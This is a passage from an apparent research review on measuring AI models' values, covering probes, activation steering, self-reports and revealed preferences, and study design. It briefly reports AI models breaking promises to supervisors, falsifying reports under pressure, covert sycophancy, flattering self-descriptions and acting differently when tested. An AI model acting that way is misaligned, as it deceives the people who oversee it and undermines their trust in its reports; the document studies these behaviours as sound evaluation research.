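Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to values. They trained probes on questions about five approaches to ethics: duties, consequences, virtues, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes were right 95 per cent of the time on virtues and 84 per cent on consequences.

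Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on questions from the other approaches. If the model represented good and bad in a single way, every probe should have worked about equally well on all the questions. Instead, the probe for duties scored 67 per cent on questions about virtues, while the probe for common sense scored 51 per cent on questions about justice, about what guessing would give. They concluded that models represent the approaches separately.

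In the same study, models gave less consistent answers when the probes for duties and consequences made confident but conflicting predictions. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B and about 0.3 in two other models. However, the analysis did not account for question difficulty, which might cause both the conflict and the inconsistency.

The probes did poorly on two later checks. When Xu and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the probes' directions, the model became more likely to pick option A or option B but no better at picking the ethical one. The probes had apparently learned, in part, the phrasing of the benchmark's questions.

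The uneven results across approaches, which Xu and colleagues still regard as sound, could also come from probes that had learned the style of the questions, because the benchmark uses a different style for each approach. Rewording the questions revealed this, which random labels would not have done.

### Does changing the activity change behaviour?

The attempt to push the activity is an example of steering, which is the most direct test of whether a direction affects what a model does. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activity:

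new activity = old activity + strength × direction

If the direction matters to the model's decisions, the decisions should change, and a random direction of the same size should have much less effect.

Zhang and colleagues steered models along their probes' directions while the models chose between two actions. In the example they describe in most detail, steering Qwen3-8B toward equality made it more likely to choose the option that fitted equality, and steering it the other way made it less likely. They had first removed cases in which the model already strongly favoured one answer, so the result shows only that steering can change close decisions. Steering had no effect on whether models judged an abstract passage to be about a value, probably because they were nearly certain to begin with.

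Not every part of a probe's direction influences behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke models' activity into simpler components, called features, and found that the features a probe relied on most overlapped only weakly with those that affected the output. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, much as psychologists have changed people's IAT scores without changing how they act.

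A direction that detects a value may therefore be a poor one for steering. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compared probe directions with "contrast" directions, which were built from the difference in activity between prompts that asked for a particular emphasis, such as social justice, and neutral prompts. The two kinds of direction were almost at right angles.

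They then steered a small Llama model toward one of four emphases as it answered questions about climate change. Another model judged whether each steered reply stressed the target more than an ordinary reply did, and whether it stressed the other three more. A result of 50 per cent means no effect:

| Direction | Stressed the target more | Stressed the others more |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% |
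| Contrast | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Contrast, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Pan and colleagues call probe directions "causally inert". In this experiment they had little effect, but about as much as uncorrected contrast directions. The correction subtracts what the four directions have in common, and it helped mostly by reducing the other emphases rather than by strengthening the target. Telling the model what to emphasise worked at least as well.

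### Side effects on other values

When steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour, the cause may be something other than the value the direction is named after. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

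Some of the effects reversed depending on which trait was steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so researchers can't predict side effects from similarity alone.

About 64 per cent of the variation in the effects of steering came from a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. The effects were mostly on behaviours, not values, but the finding suggests that studies of values should check for the same pattern. Steering that mainly makes replies more elaborate gives them more room to mention fairness, so a judge might wrongly conclude that it had made the model care more about fairness.

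Some side effects on other values are to be expected. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so a person who cares more about power should care less about equality and the welfare of others. *Steering Geometry* (2026) bases a test on this idea, steering a model toward each of 20 values in turn and measuring the effect on the other 19, with an adjustment for some values being easier to move than others. If a direction captures a value, steering along it should strengthen the neighbouring values and weaken the opposing ones.

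The effects of steering may also be short-lived. Liscio and colleagues steered models toward one of two opposing values during ten-turn conversations, while another model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one. Steering often seemed to work in the first few turns and then faded or reversed. When the steering and the simulated user pushed for opposite values, the model usually favored the value closer to its original tendency.

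They measured these changes with their value probe, not with decisions. They ran the finished text through the model again without steering, so that the probe would respond to the text and not to the steering itself. Some of their steering directions came from the same labelled texts as the probe, so part of the agreement between the directions and the probe may be shared method variance.

### Probes that predicted a model's choices

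The most successful probes are trained on what a model does rather than on texts about a value. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. They told the model which value should take priority and used another model to judge which one the reply had favoured. They then trained probes to predict whether a reply would break the stated priority.

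In three Qwen models, the probes made useful predictions before the model had written a word, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier that counted the words in the request reached 0.68 to 0.70. The gap was wider when the request did not state a priority, with the probes at 0.73 to 0.79 and the classifier at 0.47 to 0.54. It narrowed once the whole reply was available, as expected if the reply shows which value won. Counting words is a weak baseline, so a better text classifier might have matched the probes.

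Che and Wu also steered one of the models on eight pairs of values. All eight shifted as intended, by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for steering in random directions. Stronger steering made the replies less coherent.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly asked two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to choose which of two tasks to complete. From these choices they calculated how much each model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict this from the model's activity as it read the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, which explains 75 and 89 per cent of the variance. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on tasks from a topic that was not in the probe's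 training data.

A comparison probe, trained on the activity of a separate model that only encodes the content of text, did worse. The difference was more revealing when Gemma played an evil character. The original probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher, but the comparison probe did not. The original probe apparently tracked what Gemma favoured in that role, not just what the tasks were about.

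Steering strongly changed Gemma's choices but had no comparable effect on Qwen's, which the probe predicted even better. Raising the activity for one task while lowering it for the other moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task between about 1 and 99 per cent, depending on the direction of the push. Pushing in random directions had no effect. The difference between the models may come from Qwen's design, but it shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about how much the activity it detects influences behaviour.

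These probes cannot replace observing a model's choices, because Gilg and colleagues needed thousands of choices to train them. The probes can extend the results to new tasks with little extra work, but they may stop working if the model changes. When Gilg and colleagues used a version of Qwen that had been further trained to act as a sadist, the probe from the ordinary version predicted almost nothing about the sadistic version's preferences. A company that kept using the old probe after such a change could miss the change.

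## Do stated values or observed choices do better than indirect measures?

For people, direct questions usually work better than indirect measures. This is less clear for language models, because training shapes how a model describes itself as well as what it does. Observing a model's choices avoids relying on its self-description, but what it chooses also depends on how researchers present the options.

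### The case for asking people directly

Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that psychologists often turn to implicit measures because of mistaken ideas about the weaknesses of questionnaires. Toffalini, in *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite*, a set of Italian lecture slides on the article, quotes many of their figures. They reject six supposed advantages:

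| Supposed advantage of implicit measures | Corneille and Gawronski's answer |
|---|---|
| Social pressure doesn't affect them | In one study, testing people in public lowered anti-gay bias by 0.40 standard deviations on an IAT, and by 0.17 and 0.35 on two questionnaires |
| They reach unconscious thoughts | People can predict their own scores fairly well |
| They capture automatic reactions | Researchers can make people answer a questionnaire quickly |
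| They capture simple associations | Scores also reflect beliefs about how things are related, and associations also affect questionnaires |
| They capture deep-rooted attitudes that resist change | A single statement can change the scores |
| They reveal the bias of a whole region | Regional averages on the two kinds of measure correlate at up to 0.94 |

Most of these answers show that implicit measures share the weaknesses of questionnaires, which doesn't make questionnaires any better. Corneille and Gawronski, for example, accept that self-reports are poor at capturing unconscious thoughts, but they see no evidence that implicit measures capture them either.

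They then list three advantages of self-reports. The first is reliability, as questionnaires tend to be more consistent and more stable over time than implicit measures.

Self-reports also predict behaviour better. Across the available meta-analyses, they correlate with behaviour at 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.11 to 0.36 for implicit measures. But Toffalini points out that researchers usually measure some of this behaviour, such as condom use, by asking participants, so shared method variance may raise the figures for self-reports. The advantage may also depend on the topic. In the 2019 review of behaviour toward social groups, neither kind of measure clearly did better, although self-reports did much better in the 2026 adversarial collaboration.

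The third advantage is flexibility. A questionnaire can cover a complicated subject, such as a proposed change in policy, without opposing categories or special software. Even one question can be useful. Answers to single questions about feelings correlate at about 0.15 with events a year later, such as a job change or a break-up.

Unconscious bias may exist even if implicit measures don't capture it. Inzlicht credits this point to Gawronski in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*.

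In a 2025 commentary, Moreau objected that the comparison of predictive power is unfair, because psychologists usually apply implicit measures to broad attributes that people can't consciously access. Corneille and Gawronski replied that they see no reason to prefer a broader measure, and that the attributes do not seem unconscious.

Moreau also suggested using the two kinds of measure together, to see where a person's stable traits and passing reactions differ. Corneille and Gawronski answer that researchers could do this with two questionnaires, one about how people usually feel and one about how they feel now. An IAT and a questionnaire differ in so many ways that a gap between their results is very hard to interpret.

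### Measures that differ only in directness

A race IAT shows people faces and times their responses, while a typical questionnaire asks for opinions about racial groups and social policy. If the results disagree, the reason might be that the IAT is indirect, or it might be any of these other differences. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge*, proposed making the two tests as similar as possible except in directness, and called this similarity structural fit.

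Seventy-five students saw a face and then a Chinese character, as in the affect misattribution procedure. In the indirect version, they rated how pleasant the character was and tried to ignore the face. In the direct version, they rated the face and tried to ignore the character. Both versions used the same faces and rating scale. The students also filled in two standard questionnaires about race.

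| Measures compared | Both direct? | Similar format? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two questionnaires | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Direct and indirect face tasks | No | Yes | 0.64 |
| Questionnaires and direct face task | Yes | No | 0.25–0.26 |
| Questionnaires and indirect face task | No | No | 0.24–0.25 |

The format of the tests mattered much more than whether they measured attitudes directly or indirectly. Correcting for random error in the two face tasks would raise their correlation from 0.64 to about 0.91, leaving little variation for a separate implicit attitude to explain.

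However, some of this agreement may be due to shared method variance. A student who liked several of the White faces would tend to score as favouring White people on both versions, whatever their attitude to race. Payne and colleagues tried to rule this out in a later study that measured more than one attribute with more than one method. To check that matched tests are not redundant, they also put some students under pressure to avoid bias, which should affect direct ratings more than indirect ones. The correlation was 0.71 without the pressure and 0.31 with it, so the matched tests could still give different results.

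That result did not hold up when Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment with 1,103 people at eight universities. In the United States, the correlation was higher under pressure (0.58) than without it (0.47), and in Italy the pressure made no reliable difference. Ebersole and colleagues think the instructions may not have created the intended pressure. The matched tests again agreed fairly well, but it is less certain that they measure two different things.

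Structural fit also matters for claims that a language model is fair when asked directly but biased underneath. GPT-4 answered questions about ambiguous situations in the direct test and sorted words in the indirect one, so the difference in format may explain part of the gap. In a closer comparison, the model would see the same job application twice and rate the cover letter the first time and the applicant the second.

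### Specific questions for specific acts

A measure should also match the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and behaviour by their target, action, context and time. They found strong relationships between the two only when at least the target and the action matched.

Armitage and Christian give the example of exercise. To predict whether someone will go to the gym next week, a researcher should ask about exercising at the gym next week. A question about the value of good health is too general, because a person can care about health and hate gyms.

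The question "Do you value honesty?" is similarly general when put to a language model. To predict how the model would behave as a sales assistant, it would be better to ask whether it would tell a customer about a known fault in a product. A poor match between survey questions and the actions being predicted may be one reason why survey scores only weakly predicted which actions models favoured in everyday situations.

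But more precise measures cover a narrower range of behavior. A model's answer about faulty products may predict what it does in sales conversations but be little help in predicting whether it will hide its own mistakes while writing software. To find a latent value, researchers need many specific questions and evidence that the answers correlate.

### Can a model report its own values?

Some of the arguments for self-reports also apply to models. Researchers can ask models about almost any subject at little expense and easily repeat the questions thousands of times. It is less clear that the answers are reliable, since a model's answers to survey questions can change when researchers reorder the options.

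The main difference is that developers can train a model to describe itself in a particular way. A model trained only to call itself honest will give the same answer as one also trained to be honest, but only the second model's answer will be accurate. Models also seem to share the human tendency to give answers that make one look good. Salecha and colleagues reported this tendency, called social desirability bias, in models' survey answers in 2024.

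Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. Several studies have found a gap between the two in language models, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of them. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that models' stated values often differed substantially from the actions they chose. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models reported nearly identical values, agreeing much more than people do, but often didn't act in line with those values.

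If models gave near-identical answers, their self-reports would be almost useless for comparing them. Suppose 20 models all rate the importance of honesty at nine out of ten, but the rate at which they mislead users in difficult cases ranges from 1 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. Their ratings could not be used to predict which models will mislead users more often.

Self-reports and behavioural tasks often correlate weakly in people too, so a gap between a model's stated values and its choices does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding its values. *Self report and behavioral measures* points out that the correlation can be weak even when the behavioural task is reliable, and suggests that the two methods involve different processes.

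Many of the choices in these studies are also hypothetical. In a 2025 study, Gu and colleagues first asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then told each model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people, and asked it to decide whether to divert the trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is only a more detailed hypothetical, because the model had no reason to think it controlled a trolley.

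### The answer options change the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind the Gap* how much the agreement between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers it is allowed to give. They studied 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values took priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action favoured different values. They ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated a rank correlation, which shows how closely the two rankings agree.

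In some versions, the model had to pick one of two options. In others, it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two options only | Two options only | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two options only | Much higher |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

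For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the stated questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because forced choices mix real preferences with arbitrary ones. Suppose a model consistently ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and justice. If it has to choose between the last two, it might pick whichever comes first, and that pick would count as much in the ranking as its preference for truthfulness.

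Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas had the opposite effect because many models then rarely chose an action. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank the values properly. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that these models act against their stated values.

Neutral answers are hard to interpret. A model may answer "depends" because it has no preference, because its developers trained it not to take sides, or because the answer depends on the details. The best question format depends on what the researcher wants to predict. A model that has to approve or reject a loan can't answer "depends", so a forced choice is a reasonable test. But a chatbot can often ask for more information, and a forced choice would exaggerate how decisive it is.

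Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models. An earlier study had improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six. Sixteen values may be too many for a model to apply at once, especially if several are relevant to the same dilemma.

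The 16 values came from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. A model from either company may therefore rank the values by repeating what it learned about those principles, which is another reason not to treat its stated ranking as independent evidence of its values.

### Do models know why they chose?

A model might predict its choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

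Freedman and Toni then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using its choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is how many levels better A is than B on one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0, safety has a weight of 0.8, and b is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the model should choose B about 65 per cent of the time, and safety is the main reason.

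They tested four kinds of model, including GPT-5-mini, each with two reasoning settings. On 100 new problems per theme, the equations predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices. But the models named the same attribute that the equations identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. The match was no better, at 61.3 per cent, when the models scored the importance of each attribute in a separate conversation.

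The models' explanations were only moderately better than what someone could guess from seeing their choices. A sensible explanation has to name an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and often only one or two of the four attributes qualify. By a rough calculation, picking one of those at random would match about half the time. That is a fairer comparison than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among all four.

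Some mismatches occurred when two attributes mattered about equally. When the top two were closest in importance, 42 per cent of the models' explanations did not match the equation, compared with only 11 per cent when the main attribute mattered much more than the others.

The equation could also give the wrong reason for a choice, so Freedman and Toni tested it by removing information in 314 cases where the equation and the model's explanation disagreed. Removing the attribute that the equation identified changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36 per cent of the time. The models' explanations were somewhat informative, but their past choices were a better guide to what affected the next one.

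The drugs, policies and software were all invented, and the models were fairly small, so the percentages may differ for other models and decisions. The choices were also not completely stable. When the researchers reordered a problem or asked it again, two responses agreed on the choice only 73 per cent of the time.

### Making models do the task they choose

Wang and colleagues tried to make choices less hypothetical by requiring models to carry them out. They tested 20 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three experiments:

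- **Length:** The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues.
- **Questions:** The model chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 questions that people had posted on the website Quora and 20 artificial ones.
- **Work:** The model chose between tasks from different industries, taken from a test of professional work called GDPval.

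In each case, the model wrote its choice on the first line and then started the task. The researchers stopped the work tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but had not told the models about this limit.

To rank the questions and work tasks, they used Elo scores, which are best known from chess. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a model will pick the higher-scoring option:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

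A gap of 200 points means a 76 per cent chance, and a gap of 600 means 97 per cent.

The models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They tended to choose tasks that involved explaining concepts, and to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements. A question whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome scored 310 points lower than a similar question without that problem, so a model would choose it over the other only about 14 per cent of the time.

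Wang and colleagues call this last result "covert sycophancy". It shows which question a model picks when it has an alternative, but a user normally asks only one question. The experiment did not test whether the model would then soften the truth.

The models' rankings of the ten categories of question were more alike than their rankings of the nine industries. The typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for question categories and 0.5 to 0.6 for industries, and some pairs hardly agreed on industries. Two unrelated rankings of nine industries would correlate at 0.5 or more about 9 per cent of the time, so a single pair is weak evidence of agreement, but the general pattern across 20 models is more convincing.

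There was a similar contrast in how the models used free time. When they could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they also had software tools and web access, their activities differed much more from model to model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models that choose similarly in one setting may therefore choose differently in another.

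The strongest preference in the question experiment is also hard to interpret. The models nearly always favoured the artificial questions, which the researchers had designed to produce the kind of essay that models write in their free time. Wang and colleagues describe this as seeking leisure. But a language model wrote those questions and people wrote the rest, and the study found that models prefer well-written questions. The models may therefore have favoured the artificial questions partly because they were more polished.

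Other labels have the same problem. A model might avoid real estate tasks because of the industry, or because they involve long documents or tedious calculations. The researchers also lacked versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell where the preferences came from.

It is also unclear how much requiring a model to do the task it chooses improves the measurement. Economists attach real consequences to choices because a person who chooses a dull job then has to spend the afternoon doing it. Nobody knows whether a dull task burdens a language model in any comparable sense. Researchers could check by offering the same choices with and without the requirement. If the answers were the same, a simpler hypothetical question would be enough.

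Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here because most of the choices have no obviously correct answer. Their argument is plausible for a choice between metaphors and longer lists of metaphors, but less so for obscene questions, which a model may avoid because it expects testers to disapprove.

### Are the preferences coherent?

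A model may favour some options in an experiment without having stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and argued that coherent value systems emerge inside models as they grow.

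Coherence here partly means avoiding cycles in preferences. A model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking of the three. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle.

Wang and colleagues found the same trend when models had to do what they chose. On the Quora questions, more capable models usually had a lower rate of cycles (the correlation was −0.67). They also had stronger preferences.

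Part of the trend may come from position bias, since several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias creates cycles even if a model has consistent preferences. When they removed the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it was only −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, which could easily be due to chance. The finding about strength is more secure because the researchers had adjusted those figures for position.

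Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That makes sense for predicting what a model will choose, but the results are less convincing as evidence about values, because a model that stops favouring the option listed first does not necessarily have clearer values.

Critics think that the format of the questions creates much of the apparent consistency. Mahajan and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2025) and Balepur and colleagues (2025) to argue that forced choices make answers very sensitive to framing and generalise poorly. Mahajan and colleagues' own results support this, since many models had no clear ranking of values once they could answer "depends". But some of their results support the other side. When they allowed neutral answers only to the questions about stated values, stated and revealed rankings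 agreed better in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 between capability and agreement across 16 models.

Coherent choices can also come from a rule that has nothing to do with values. A model that always picked the option with the longer description would never produce a cycle, and its preferences would look extremely strong. But rewriting the descriptions would reverse many of its choices, while a real preference for less poverty over a kayak should not change.

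Preferences can also fail to affect behaviour outside the choice itself. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work from models by offering outcomes that matched their stated preferences, and found no reliable effect. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

The evidence suggests that models have preferences in a limited sense. When the format stays the same, their choices are regular enough to predict, as Freedman and Toni showed, and more capable models tend to choose more decisively. If models had coherent value systems, their priorities would also stay the same when the format changed, but so far they often change.

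## How could a measure of an AI system's values be validated?

To validate such a measure, researchers would have to show that it predicts behaviour they chose in advance and that it improves on the system's self-reports. It should also detect a value in models that researchers have trained to have it. None of the association tests, survey scores or probes described so far has passed all these checks. Honesty under pressure is a good value to start with, because researchers have already built tasks in which lying helps a model succeed.

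### Defining the value and the behaviour

Lin advises researchers to begin with the claim they want to make, because a claim about a psychological attribute needs much more evidence than a claim that a model can do a task. Here, honesty under pressure could mean a model's tendency to tell the truth to the people it works for when a lie would help it finish its task. Honest mistakes don't count as lies, so the researchers must test the model on facts it demonstrably knows. Refusals don't count as lies either, since a model might refuse out of caution.

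*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks that fit this definition. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. In the other, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. A log of the model's actions shows whether it broke its promise, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model.

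The researchers should publish the scenarios, scoring rules and main analysis before they collect any data. Otherwise, because testing a language model is so cheap, they could try 20 definitions of dishonesty and keep the one their measure happens to predict.

The behaviour used to validate a score also has to match the score's intended use. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes one study in which models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon, and another in which a model gave equivalent scores to similar résumés from men and women. An employer who wants a model to score résumés should give more weight to the résumé study.

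### Choosing the measures

The researchers need at least two measures of honesty in different formats, so that the measures don't agree merely because they share a format. They could use a self-report about specific situations, an association test, and a probe trained on the model's choices in other scenarios.

The IAT guidelines by Greenwald and colleagues would help with the association test. They recommend familiar categories and examples that are easy to sort, because slow sorting can make a category look disliked. In one study, results changed when the flowers included nettles and poison ivy and the insects included butterflies. Pilot testing can catch such problems. Researchers could first check that a model sorts every word correctly when the test involves only one pair of categories.

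The self-report should include opposite statements, such as "I admit my mistakes" and "I hide my mistakes". A questionnaire with only positive statements would mostly measure how readily a model agrees. *GYROval* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Among people, scores on opposite sets of statements were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be. Among models, the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81), so a model that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with its opposite.

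### Checking that the score is stable

A score should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Lin recommends repeating each prompt in new conversations, rewording it, and trying other settings and model versions. Prompts need repeating even at a temperature of 0 because outputs can still vary. Rewording can change the results a great deal. In one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

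*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to measure chance variation. Kaplan asked 40 configurations of two small models the same questions twice, so the true difference between the two rounds was always zero. On questions about self-interest, the measured differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, but a typical one was about 3 points in either direction. A 2-point gap between two versions of a model would therefore be very weak evidence of a change.

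A score should also change when something relevant does. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, take this check from economists who ask people how much they would pay for things that have no market price. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a tax that would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. The equivalent check in the honesty study would be whether the measures change as the pressure to lie increases. Alexander and Kling point out that passing such checks shows that a model's answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct.

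### When two tests agree for the wrong reason

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several attributes with several methods and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait–multimethod table. In the invented example below, researchers measured honesty and caution in 200 unrelated models using a word-sorting test, a test based on word probabilities, and observed behaviour. Reliabilities are in brackets.

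| Invented data | Honesty, sorting | Caution, sorting | Honesty, probabilities | Caution, probabilities | Honesty, behaviour | Caution, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, sorting | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Caution, sorting | 0.62 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Honesty, probabilities | 0.70 | 0.58 | (0.88) | | | |
| Caution, probabilities | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 | (0.87) | | |
| Honesty, behaviour | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | (0.80) | |
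| Caution, behaviour | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | (0.82) |

The two association tests of honesty correlate at 0.70. Honesty and caution also correlate, at 0.62 within the sorting test and at 0.57 or 0.58 even when the two scores come from different tests. Most of the agreement between the honesty tests therefore comes from something that all four association scores share, such as how consistently a model pairs good words with one another, so the 0.70 correlation is weak evidence that both tests measure honesty.

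Neither association test predicts honest behaviour, with correlations of only 0.08 and 0.10. Random error can't explain these low correlations, because all the measures are reliable and correcting the 0.08 for attenuation would raise it only to 0.09. A good test of honesty would correlate strongly with honest behaviour and much more weakly with caution.

Models can answer a questionnaire consistently even when their answers barely correlate with how people rate their behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked each model every question 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93. Three AI judges then rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, and 151 people rated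 300 of them. The judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average, but the models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09.

On one scale, which measured how well a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have thought the scale worked. Humans should therefore check at least some of the scoring in an honesty study, especially where the scores can't be checked against a log.

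Benosman (2025), in *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots*, found that stable measures of bias can correlate only weakly with each other. Three tests of racial bias in GPT-4o had retest correlations between 0.855 and 1, but the correlations between the tests were below 0.25.

### How many models would the study need?

The researchers would next correlate each measure with honest behaviour in new scenarios, and test the incremental validity of the other measures over self-report.

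An indirect measure can do well when it is tested against a closely related behavior. Lin cites a study by Ma and colleagues, who adapted the IAT to measure how positively models treat neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models later wrote. But word associations are much closer to the tone of a text than to a decision about whether to lie, so an indirect measure of honesty would probably correlate less strongly with behavior.

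Weak correlations require large samples. This formula gives the approximate number of independent units needed for 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

n = (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.20, z is 0.203 and the study needs about 194 models. With 24 models, as in Andric's study of altruism, a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.54 or higher. Even the best-designed studies of the IAT found an average correlation of only 0.37. If self-report explained 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour and adding a second measure raised this to 13 per cent, a study would also need more than 170 models to detect the improvement.

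These numbers assume that the models are independent, but models from one family often share training data, architecture and fine-tuning methods. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 vision-language models answered correctly. The results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

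Choosing models from different companies only partly removes the dependence between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The similarity between models in the same family can also be modest. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 56 of 93 models gave answers most similar to those of a model in their own family, compared with an expected 43. These studies examined answers and errors, so the dependence might be stronger or weaker for honesty.

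Suppose the 24 models come from six families of four, and family accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in both the test scores and honest behaviour. A correlation across the models would then be about as uncertain as one from ten unrelated models, and the study could reliably detect a correlation only if it were about 0.8 or stronger.

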